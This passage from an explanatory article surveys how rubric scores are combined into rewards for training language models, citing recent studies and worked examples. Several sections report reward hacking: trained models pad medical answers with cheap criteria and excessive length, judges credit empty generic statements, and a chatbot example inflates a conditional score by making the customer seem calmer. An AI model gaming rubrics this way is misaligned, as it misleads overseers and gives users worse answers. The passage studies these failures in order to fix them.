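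| Reward | | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The cautious answer wins, although it doesn't answer the question. Under the instructions for writing the rubrics, an answer that lacks something essential is invalid, but the formula deducts less than a fifth of the total for the cautious answer's omission. As *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out, a model can recover the reward it loses on a critical criterion by meeting easier ones.

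*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) limits this kind of compensation. An answer gets no reward if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or between 0.5 and 1 on two or more. The cautious answer would get 0. But an answer that scored 0.95 on two essential criteria would also get 0, even though one that scored 0.5 on one and 1 on the other would keep its reward.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. Developers then don't have to choose numerical weights, but they can't see how the judge trades one criterion against another. This method did best overall when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, using GRPO with sixteen answers per prompt. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, the model trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than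 one trained on ratings from 1 to 10 by a judge without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it scored up to 7% higher.

In another comparison, they trained models on some HealthBench prompts and tested them on a thousand others.

| What the judge received besides the prompt and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
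| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric clearly helps a judge with no other guidance. But a reference answer alone helps almost as much as a rubric written without one, so part of the benefit may come from telling the judge what a good answer contains. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so it may favour models trained on them. That objection doesn't apply to the gain on multiple-choice questions, which was smaller. The labels seem to have contributed little, since removing them raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8% in a separate test.

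### Three leaflets

A judge's score of 0.7 may mean that the answer meets 70% of the criteria by weight. It may also be the probability that the answer meets a particular criterion, which is how *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) interprets its judge's scores. Or it may mean that the answer certainly meets one criterion, but only to degree 0.7.

Suppose a judge grades leaflets about a new medicine on four equally weighted criteria: whether the leaflet gives the right dose, lists the side effects, says when to call a doctor, and is easy to follow. The first leaflet leaves out the side effects but is otherwise perfect. The second meets the other three criteria fully but is easy to follow only to degree 0.6. When asked whether it is easy to follow, the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, because the leaflet is easier to follow than not. The third seems to meet every criterion,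 but the judge gives only a 0.6 probability that the dose is right, and it is in fact wrong.

| Leaflet | Share of criteria judged "yes" | Average probability of "yes" | Average degree of fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No side effects | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Partly easy to follow | 1 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Wrong dose | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The leaflet with the wrong dose ties for first place if the reward is the share of criteria judged "yes", but for last if the reward is the degree of fulfilment. To calculate the degree of fulfilment, the judge would have to know the right dose. Checking the dose would remove the uncertainty about the third leaflet, as a phone call would for the Poplar, but the second leaflet needs rewriting.

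In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn more when the judge can report degrees. The judge either gave a true-or-false verdict on each criterion or rated from 0 to 10 how far the answer met it. The researchers trained two small models on medical and scientific questions. Ratings led to a higher average test score than verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 that used the stronger of two judges. Many of the gains were small, such as 0.269 against 0.261 on HealthBench.

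Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage to a drop in ties, which occurred in all eight training settings when the judge gave ratings. The advantage doesn't seem to come from better judgments, because the stronger judge agreed with the reference labels less often when it gave ratings than when it answered true or false. Those labels were majority votes by three larger models on whether an answer met each criterion, so they can't show whether 6 out of 10 was the right rating for an answer that was only partly clear. The experiment gives some reason to train on ratings, but not to treat them as degrees of truth.

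### When seven of ten raters prefer an answer

Developers can also ask people which of two answers they prefer, instead of having them score each answer separately. If seven of ten raters choose answer A, a hard label records only that A won, while a soft label records the share, 0.7. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) makes soft labels this way and discards pairs that split the raters evenly.

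Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs without using a judge's score as a reward. Let *m* be a multiple of how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the other answer. In the version used by *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), training reduces the quantity

−[*q* log σ(*m*) + (1 − *q*) log σ(−*m*)]

Here *q* is the label and σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The quantity has slope σ(*m*) − *q* and is lowest where σ(*m*) = *q*. With a soft label of 0.7, the best value of *m* is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With a hard label, *q* is 1 and the quantity keeps falling as *m* grows, so training always favors a stronger preference for A.

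A soft label measures the share of raters who prefer A, not how much better they find it. If ten raters all find A slightly better, *q* is 1. If seven find it far better and three find it slightly worse, *q* is only 0.7. Training then pushes harder for the slight improvement, much as a yes-or-no survey favoured the Fir over the Elm.

Soft labels also require several raters for each pair. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes that most datasets have too few raters to estimate a probability reliably, so it uses a language model to produce the missing preferences. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists three ways to get a soft label from a judge. Developers can ask the same question repeatedly and average the answers, ask for a number, or read the probabilities the judge assigns to the possible replies. The first two resemble ways of asking people for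 degrees, and they raise the same questions about what the number means.

### Scores without an upper limit

Reading off probabilities is also a convenient way to score a single criterion. The developer asks the judge whether an answer meets the criterion, and the judge assigns a probability to each word it could produce next. The log-odds score is

*D* = log *P*(Yes) − log *P*(No)

It is 0 when the two replies are equally probable, positive when "Yes" is more probable, and negative when "No" is. If these are the only possible replies, the scores are as follows.

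| Probability of "Yes" | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds score | 0 | 0.85 | 2.20 | 4.60 | 6.91 |

Raising the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.999 adds more to the score than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. Suppose a leaflet fully meets the criterion of plainly listing the side effects. Listing them again in bold might still make "Yes" more probable and earn a higher reward, which could make up for a failure on another criterion. The score behaves like typicality, which can keep rising after a word fully applies.

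*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) restores an upper limit by applying σ to the log-odds, which turns them back into a probability. But if the judge gives extreme probabilities, this removes most of the differences between answers. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 94% of the probabilities from one judge, Mistral-7B, were above 0.98 or below 0.02.

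Such extreme scores are not realistic measures of confidence. Mistral's log-odds averaged about 22 higher for answers that met a criterion than for answers that didn't, and a difference of 22 multiplies the odds by more than three billion. Yet when Fan and colleagues reduced the same scores to yes or no, the average difference was 0.71, while a perfect judge's would be 1.

### Equal weights with unequal influence

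Fan and colleagues define a criterion's reward gain as the difference between a judge's average score for answers that meet the criterion and its average score for answers that don't. If a reward averages the scores for several criteria, those with larger gains influence it more, even when all the weights are equal. Gains differ because some criteria are more ambiguous than others, and because a judge can check some more reliably. A vague criterion may therefore influence the reward less simply because the judge scores it less decisively.

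Suppose a friendly leaflet is polite and easy to follow but runs to more than 200 words. A curt leaflet is under 200 words but is neither polite nor easy to follow. The judge gives them these log-odds scores:

| Criterion | Friendly | Curt | Friendly, clipped | Curt, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 words | −10 | 10 | −2 | 4 |
| Polite | 4 | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| Easy to follow | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
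| Average | −1 | 2.33 | 1.67 | 0.33 |

The friendly leaflet meets two criteria and the curt one meets only one, but the curt leaflet has the higher average before clipping. Fan and colleagues break the difference between two rewards into three parts:

*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ = *B* + *G* + *E*

*B* is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain. The gains in the example are 20, 6 and 4, which average 10. The friendly leaflet meets one more criterion, so *B* is 10/3, or 3.33. *G* is the effect of unequal gains. The gains for "polite" and "easy to follow" are 4 and 6 below average, and the gain for "under 200 words" is 10 above, so *G* is (−4 − 6 − 10)/3, or −6.67. *E* is the effect of individual scores differing from the judge's usual scores for answers that do or don't meet a criterion. It is 0 here because each gain comes from only two leaflets. The total is −3.33, so the curt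 leaflet scores higher.

Unequal gains can also help if the better answer happens to meet the criteria with large gains. Fan and colleagues measured their effect on PointRubric, a benchmark by Xie and colleagues with four answers per question and six criteria per answer. With Mistral as judge, the rewards ordered 99.00% of pairs correctly when *G* was positive, but only 86.44% when it was negative.

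Fan and colleagues tried making the gains equal, but this made the rankings worse. They used the benchmark's labels to rescale each criterion's scores, so that answers failing the criterion averaged 0 and answers meeting it averaged 1. The share of groups with every answer in the right order fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. Their explanation is that rescaling removes *G* but enlarges *E*. A score that is 3 too high becomes 0.15 too high after rescaling if the gain is 20, but 0.75 too high if the gain is 4.

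The rescaling may account for part of the fall. If all the answers in a group met a criterion, or none did, its gain couldn't be calculated and its scores weren't rescaled. Random differences of several points on that criterion then counted alongside rescaled gains of 1 on the others. But this can't easily explain why rankings also worsened for probabilities, which already lay between 0 and 1. The share for probabilities fell from 74.58% to 71.70%.

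The labels are also less certain than the term "ground truth" suggests, because they come from GPT-4o, another language model. When Xie and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 90.9% of the labels, weighted by importance, and most disagreements concerned qualities such as clarity and completeness. Each label is also either yes or no. If a leaflet is easy to follow to degree 0.6 and the judge gives it a middling score, Fan and colleagues' analysis counts that score as a deviation, even though it may describe the leaflet best.

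Their own remedy is to limit extreme scores. The method pools all the scores in a group and splits them into a low and a high cluster so that scores are as close as possible to their cluster's median, or middle value. It then raises any score below the low cluster's median to that median, and lowers any score above the high cluster's median to that one. In the example, the medians are −2 and 4, so the curt leaflet's 10 for length becomes 4, the friendly leaflet's −10 becomes −2, and the friendly leaflet now wins.

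On PointRubric, clipping raised the share of correctly ranked groups from 75.30% to 77.22%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the upper limit. Across two judges and two benchmarks, clipping at both ends ranked 1,007 of 1,964 groups correctly, and clipping only from above ranked 1,004. An upper limit works much like a membership function that levels off at 1, but here the limit depends on the other answers in the group. If every answer is poor, the limit may be far below full satisfaction.

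Fan and colleagues used GRPO to improve Mistral's writing and tested it on WritingBench, where another model grades the writing. Mistral scored 43.32 before training and, averaged over three runs each, 45.83 after training with raw log-odds as the reward, 48.53 with probabilities and 52.24 with clipped scores. These differences are much larger than one would expect from the differences in ranking accuracy, though the experiment involved only one model and one kind of task.

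Unequal gains also affect deliberately chosen weights. PointRubric gives mandatory requirements three times the weight of other criteria. Fan and colleagues tested whether using these weights in the reward would reproduce the ranking the weights define. Using them in the reward lowered accuracy in four of ten settings compared with equal weights, and made no difference in two.

### One quality behind many verdicts

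Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, don't add up points. They treat the criteria like questions in an exam, where each result is evidence of a student's ability. Every answer has an unknown quality *z*, and every criterion has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. The probability that the answer meets the criterion is

*P* = Φ(*a*(*z* − *b*))

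where Φ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. An answer whose quality equals the difficulty has an even chance of meeting the criterion, and a higher discrimination makes the chance rise more steeply with quality. A small network predicts *a* and *b* from the prompt and the wording of the criterion, and keeps adjusting them to new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of *z* that best explains all the verdicts on an answer, given a starting assumption that most qualities are near 0.

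Suppose "polite", "gives the right dose" and "easy to follow" have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, every discrimination is 1, and the starting assumption about quality is a normal distribution with variance 1. A polite leaflet that gives the right dose but is hard to follow has an estimated quality of 0.34. A rude leaflet that gives the right dose and is easy to follow gets 0.25. A points system with equal weights would give both two thirds. The method thus ranks the polite leaflet higher, but a patient might reasonably prefer the rude one she can follow. Discrimination measures how much a verdict reveals about overall quality, whereas a weight represents how much the criterion matters. A criterion only weakly related to the others will therefore have little influence on the estimate, even if patients' safety depends on it.

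Averaged over four datasets, the main model that Yazdani and colleagues trained met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria with the method than with the usual points system. For two other models, the differences were −0.2 and 0.1 points. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A more practical benefit is that the method can be used to choose which criteria to check. With half the criteria judged, the main model came within 0.1 points of its result under the points system with all of them judged.

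The method assumes that, among answers of equal quality, the verdict on one criterion doesn't help predict the verdict on another. "Brief" and "concise" break this assumption, because a wordy answer usually fails both for the same reason. Yazdani and colleagues found extra dependence of this kind between criteria with similar wording. The method also assumes that a better answer is more likely to meet each criterion, which fails when criteria conflict, as "brief" and "thorough" do. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that a model that represents several qualities could handle rubrics with such trade-offs, but it would again need a rule for combining those qualities into one reward.

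## What optimization does to a graded reward

When an agent picks the best of three hotels, errors in their scores can do only limited harm. But a model in training writes many thousands of answers, and training shifts it towards whatever scores well, so it tends to find errors that nobody noticed when writing the rubric. Over-optimization begins when the score keeps rising after the quality it should measure has stopped improving.

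### "My baby has a fever"

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) examined what happens when training rewards the kind of compensation that let the cautious answer about sodium bicarbonate win without stating a dose. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions with about thirty criteria each. Another language model, Doubao-mini, judged whether each answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted sum of these judgments. They used GRPO with eight answers per question for 300 steps, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

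Another judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then graded the models on HealthBench conversations in two ways. *Rubric coverage* is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, similar to those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that doctors wrote and that were not used in training. They cover whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

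Training raised the 4B model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness also fell, from 62.5 to 29.5. Published work usually reports only coverage, and by that measure alone the training would have looked successful.

In one HealthBench case, the user writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained 4B model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the doctors' two criteria. One criterion is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care. On average, the trained model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's.

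The result depends on how well DeepSeek-V4-Pro applies the doctors' criteria. On answers that doctors had also graded, its agreement with individual doctors was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average doctor. It did worse on complex responses, with 0.45 against the doctors' 0.57. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna also compared pairs of answers without a rubric. Among the pairs where a judge's choice was stable, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna chose it 94% of the time. The fall in appropriateness therefore isn't just a product of the doctors' criteria.

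### Why cheap criteria attract the optimizer

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. One is the right decision about going to hospital, which the model makes 40% of the time. Another is a reminder to drink fluids, which the model gives 50% of the time. The model can raise the second figure to 100% by adding a stock sentence to every answer. This increases its expected reward by 0.05, as much as raising the first figure to 90%, which would require much better medical reasoning.

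This happens because the reward is a weighted sum, so its expected value is the weighted sum of the chances of meeting each criterion. Raising the chance of meeting a criterion by one percentage point adds a fixed amount to the expected reward, however hard that increase is to achieve and whatever else the answer gets wrong. The researchers acknowledge that this shows what increases the reward but doesn't prove that training will find it.

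Before any training, they edited the model's answers to 300 medical questions to see which edits raised the reward. The table shows how each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100, under the weighted sum and under two versions that group the criteria.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | Rewritten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
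| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, deleting the key advice changes the score no more than rephrasing the answer does. A model that drops the advice and names one extra item should score about six points higher.

### Length, weights and a penalty for changing

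Long answers are an obvious possible cause, so the researchers tested that explanation along with several others. Here are the results for the 4B model.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 |
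| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| One rewritten group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. Changing the weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalized needless tests, but the model could still earn points separately for everything else.

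A KL penalty discourages a model from moving far from the word probabilities it had before training. The strong penalty kept appropriateness at 49.3, but only because the model learned little, as its coverage shows. With weaker penalties, appropriateness stayed between 25 and 28 while coverage fell.

Training lowered the model's appropriateness score whichever judge evaluated it, but the size of the drop varied. Under GPT-5.6-luna, a stricter judge, the score fell from 33.7 to 14.4. Under Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, it fell from 78.0 to 69.8. Developers who evaluate a model with a judge similar to the one used in training may therefore miss much of the drop.

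The training questions and rubrics weren't harmful in themselves. A model trained to imitate answers released with the dataset, each the best of six by rubric score, reached 66.3 for appropriateness, higher than the untrained model. Its HealthBench coverage was about the same as that of the rewritten groups. It did worse elsewhere, losing 5.7 points on medical exam questions. But imitation did better than any of the rewards in the table on the medical conversations that the training was meant to improve.

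### Thirty-two criteria in four groups

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, divides the criteria into two to five groups. For a question from a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it turned 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing an emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), the expected examinations (36) and clear communication (20). An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every requirement in the group.

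If an answer's chances of meeting the criteria are independent, the gain from improving on one criterion is proportional to the chance that the answer meets all the others in the group. In a group of four, that chance is 12.5% if the model meets each of the other three half the time, and 73% if it meets each of them 90% of the time. Supplying the last missing requirement therefore raises the reward much more than adding an easy item to an otherwise poor answer.

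Grouping the criteria without changing their wording raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, about a third of the way back to the untrained model. ProRubric also has a language model rewrite each group as a paragraph describing what would make an answer fail, such as leaving out the advice to seek urgent care. This version scored 36.8 for appropriateness and 35.0 for coverage, beating the weighted sum on both, but its appropriateness was still 17.3 points below the untrained model's. ProRubric still adds the groups' rewards together, and the trained model still wrote answers averaging 9,800 characters.

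Other results from the study count against the researchers' conclusion that the medical criteria are not to blame. They added one fixed criterion to every list, with the weight of an average group, that rewards the model for answering the question, staying within its scope and suiting the person asking. Appropriateness then rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with an ordinary weighted sum, almost as much as with grouping. The researchers left this criterion out of ProRubric because it covers nearly the same thing as the doctors' criteria, but its effect suggests that the original lists omitted something important. Combining it with ProRubric gave 43.1, so changing the criteria and changing the combining rule both helped.

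Giving partial credit for each group of criteria, or asking the judge for one rating of the whole answer from 1 to 10, worked about as well as requiring an answer to meet every criterion in a group. In all three versions, no single criterion earns a separate reward.

Outside medicine, the researchers graded answers on four general criteria, such as whether an answer addresses the main request first and avoids unnecessary material. The table shows how the 4B model's score changed from before training.

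| Subject | Weighted sum | Rewritten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Training on a weighted sum clearly improved writing, and the researchers don't know why. In science, grouping the criteria without rewriting them helped little, and the judges disagreed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in about 90% of the pairs it decided. The science rubrics were also much shorter than the others and included negative weights, so either the subject or the type of rubric could explain why the science results differed. All these results come from single replies by two small models, and language models did the grading.

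### Two judges that drift apart

In the medical experiment, most of the damage came early. When the researchers repeated the training and saved the 4B model every 50 steps, its appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by the end. In another experiment, training improved the answers at first.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to questions from a different source. For the 8B model in medicine, both scores rose until about step 240, when Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2%. Sonnet's score then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising, to 72%. In science, Sonnet's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the same pattern in 2023 for reward models, which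 learn to predict human preferences.

A judge that always scored ten points too high would raise its own curve but couldn't make the other judge's curve fall. A stronger judge that gave the model's new style lower scores might produce a fall even if the answers hadn't got worse. Yang and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out from the two curves. But late in training, the model's answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit, which makes a real decline much more likely.

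To remedy this, they omit a random selection of criteria at each training step. The same reduced rubric applies to all the answers to a question, so the comparison between them remains fair. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8B model, both the peak and the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria omitted | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
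| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Omitting criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In both subjects, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better result than continuing, however many criteria were omitted. Developers can stop at the peak only if they can afford regular checks by a stronger judge, which cost twenty times as much here.

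Randomly leaving out criteria might help because it makes the training signal less steady for an answer that depends on a single criterion. Suppose two answers are each 3 points above their group's average, the first because of one criterion worth 3 points and the second because of three criteria worth 1 point each. If every criterion has an even chance of being left out, both leads average 1.5 points. But the first lead is always either 3 or 0, while the second is 1 or 2 points three times out of four. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation. On average, a model can still make up for a missing important point with several easy ones.

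Repeated criteria weaken the method. If a rubric asks for a reply that is "brief" and "concise", and each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and keeping or omitting each group as a whole. This raised the stronger judge's score further for every model size in both subjects.

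A method called POW3R gives extra weight to the criteria that distinguish most between the answers in a group. In medicine it did worse than ordinary training, with a late score of 27.0% compared with 28.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that POW3R puts more pressure on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

### A gate and a graph

Making some criteria necessary conditions for the others can also limit compensation. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, from May 2026, does this with the gate that gave the cautious answer no reward. The researchers trained a model that answers questions about images and compared it with one whose reward depended only on the final answer. With three sets of training questions, average scores over 15 benchmarks rose from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1, and from 77.4 to 78.2.

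These gains come from a package of changes that also improves the judge, so they don't show how much the gate contributed. If a criterion asks for a particular time or number, a language model extracts the value from the answer without seeing the correct value, and a program compares the two. In tests, removing the program raised the rate of undeserved credit from 11.5% to 15.1% on answers that never stated a final choice, and from 18.0% to 21.2% on answers designed to fool the judge.

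Before applying the gate, the training program stretches each criterion's scores within a group of answers, so whether an answer passes can depend on the others. Suppose the threshold for this step is 0.5 and three answers score 0.4, 0.55 and 0.95 on an essential criterion. The middle answer's score becomes 0.27, so it fails. If the worst answer had scored 0.5 instead of 0.4, the middle answer's score would have become 0.56, which is enough for partial satisfaction. An answer's reward can therefore drop to 0 because another answer got worse, much as the opening of the Rowan changed the choice between Alder and Birch.

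A gate treats each essential criterion as a condition for the entire reward. The method in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, from June 2026, instead uses a graph to record which criteria depend on which others. For instance, an answer shouldn't get full credit for using evidence well if its facts are wrong. If criterion *i* has a score *p*ᵢ and depends on criteria *j*, its adjusted score is

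*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ × Π(*q*ⱼ + (1 − *q*ⱼ)λⱼᵢ)

Here Π multiplies the terms for all the prerequisites, and λⱼᵢ is the share of credit that remains if prerequisite *j* fails, which is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for its use of evidence and 0.3 for factual accuracy, and accuracy is a strong prerequisite. Its adjusted score for evidence is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. A plain weighted sum would count the full 0.9, and a strict gate would count 0.

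The researchers trained two models with each of these rules and averaged their scores over benchmarks in medicine, writing and law.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict gate on each prerequisite | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Graph with gradual discounts | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The strict gate did worse than no gate. The researchers suggest that when a judge makes mistakes, a strict gate removes credit that an answer deserves. This is a reason to improve the judge before relying on gates. It doesn't directly contradict the image model's better scores, because that model had a different kind of gate and a judge trained for its task.

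These benchmarks also use rubrics, so a higher score could hide the kind of damage that the medical study found. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred the graph to the weighted sum in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties. This is more reassuring, but they judged how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether the medical or legal facts were right.

One can also write the dependencies into the criteria and keep the weighted sum. "Uses evidence well" might become "uses evidence well, provided the facts are right". Averaged over both models, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, while the graph reached 73.3, so clearer wording alone achieved about half of the graph's gain.

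### Credit for empty assurances

All these combining rules rely on the judge's verdicts. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit anyway. Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit, because the answer lacks what the judge is rewarding.

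To find out how common it is, they took 1,000 answers that had received credit during training and had GPT-5.5 edit them, removing everything that could satisfy the criterion in one version and only generic statements in the other. Two judges then graded the edited answers.

| Judge | Still gave credit without the required content | Still gave credit without the generic statements |
|---|---|---|
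| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

For GPT-4o-mini, removing the required content made only 11 points more difference than removing filler. GPT-4o-mini was also the training judge in Yang and colleagues' experiment, so the same mistake may have contributed to the gap between their two judges.

One such mistake can reverse the effect of training on an answer. Suppose four answers score 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.2 of the first answer's score is vacuous credit. The first answer is above the average of 0.575, so GRPO makes it more likely. Its correct score of 0.5 would be below the new average of 0.525, so GRPO would make it less likely.

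In Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, the judge gives an answer three ratings on each criterion: whether it satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether its claims are supported. The lowest rating becomes the score for that criterion. If the judge gave the stent answer 0.9, 0 and 0.8, it would get 0. Using the minimum makes sense here because a convincing tone shouldn't make up for missing content. MetaRubric still adds up the scores for different criteria, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another.

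The method also revises the criteria during training. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model often fails, but it doesn't let optional ones outweigh essential ones. A separate small model tries to answer factual questions using only the trained model's reply, and the reward includes the small model's success rate.

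MetaRubric raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, from 72.4% with ordinary GRPO to 78.4%. It raised a Gemma model's accuracy from 51.6% to 72.0%, though another version of GRPO reached 70.8% without MetaRubric. Fan and Yoon trained each version only once.

Letting the criteria and weights change contributed more to the gains than checking for missing content. On difficult HealthBench conversations, Qwen3-4B scored 13.02 with the full method. Removing the checks lowered the score by 1.22 points. Keeping the checks but holding the criteria and weights constant lowered it by 3.17 points to 9.85, below the 10.56 achieved with ordinary GRPO. Stricter judging may therefore need clearer criteria to be useful, although single runs aren't enough to establish this.

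The repairs change different parts of the reward:

| Repair | Combining rule | Judge | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRubric | An answer must meet all the requirements in a group | Unchanged | Rewritten, with reasons for failure |
| Gate | Failing an essential criterion removes the reward | A program checks values where possible | Labelled essential or additional |
| Dependency graph | A failed prerequisite reduces credit | Unchanged | Unchanged |
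| Random omission | The sum covers a changing selection | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| MetaRubric | Weights change with the model's failures | Checks for content and support | Clarified during training |

### "If the customer is upset, be brief"

A company might give a chatbot the instruction "if the customer is upset, be brief". If the customer is upset to degree *a* and the reply is brief to degree *b*, the Łukasiewicz rule for "if", familiar from the sorites paradox about childhood, gives the instruction degree

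min(1, 1 − *a* + *b*)

If the customer is upset to degree 0.6 and the reply is brief to degree 0.3, the instruction is satisfied to degree 0.7. The chatbot can raise this to 1 by making the reply brief to degree 0.6. But the degree also reaches 1 if the reply stays the same and the customer counts as upset only to degree 0.3.

A chatbot might exploit this if the judge estimates how upset the customer is after reading the whole exchange. It could begin its long reply with "Thank you for your patience and your kind message", which makes the customer seem calmer. In a longer conversation the reply might actually calm the customer, which would be welcome but isn't what the instruction asked for.

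Other rules for "if" reward the two changes differently. The table shows the effect of making the reply 0.1 briefer or counting the customer as 0.1 less upset.

| Rule for "if" | Degree at 0.6 and 0.3 | Reply 0.1 briefer | Customer 0.1 less upset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz: min(1, 1 − *a* + *b*) | 0.70 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Goguen: min(1, *b*/*a*) | 0.50 | +0.17 | +0.10 |
| Reichenbach: 1 − *a* + *ab* | 0.58 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
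| Kleene–Dienes: max(1 − *a*, *b*) | 0.40 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Gödel: 1 if *a* ≤ *b*, otherwise *b* | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0 |

Under the Kleene–Dienes rule, the chatbot can at first raise its score only by making the customer seem calmer, not by making its reply slightly briefer. Under the Gödel rule, the score jumps from 0.3 to 1 as soon as the customer counts as no more upset than the reply is brief, even though this rule looks the safest.

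The dependency graph in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* instead multiplies a conditional criterion's score by the degree to which its condition holds. If the customer is upset to degree 0.6 and the reply is brief to degree 0.3, a reward for brevity would be 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, which the chatbot could increase by making the customer seem *more* upset. A penalty for a reply that isn't brief would be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Subtracting it from 1 gives 0.58, the same result as the Reichenbach rule, so the chatbot would again benefit if the customer seemed calmer.

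It is safer to have the judge rate the customer's message before it sees any reply, and to use that rating for every reply in the group. The chatbot can then improve its score only by being briefer. If the customer is rated annoyed to degree 0.6, the Łukasiewicz rule stops rewarding brevity once the reply is brief to degree 0.6, while the Reichenbach rule keeps rewarding it up to degree 1. A company that doesn't want very short replies to mildly annoyed customers should prefer the Łukasiewicz rule.

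### Where the gradient goes

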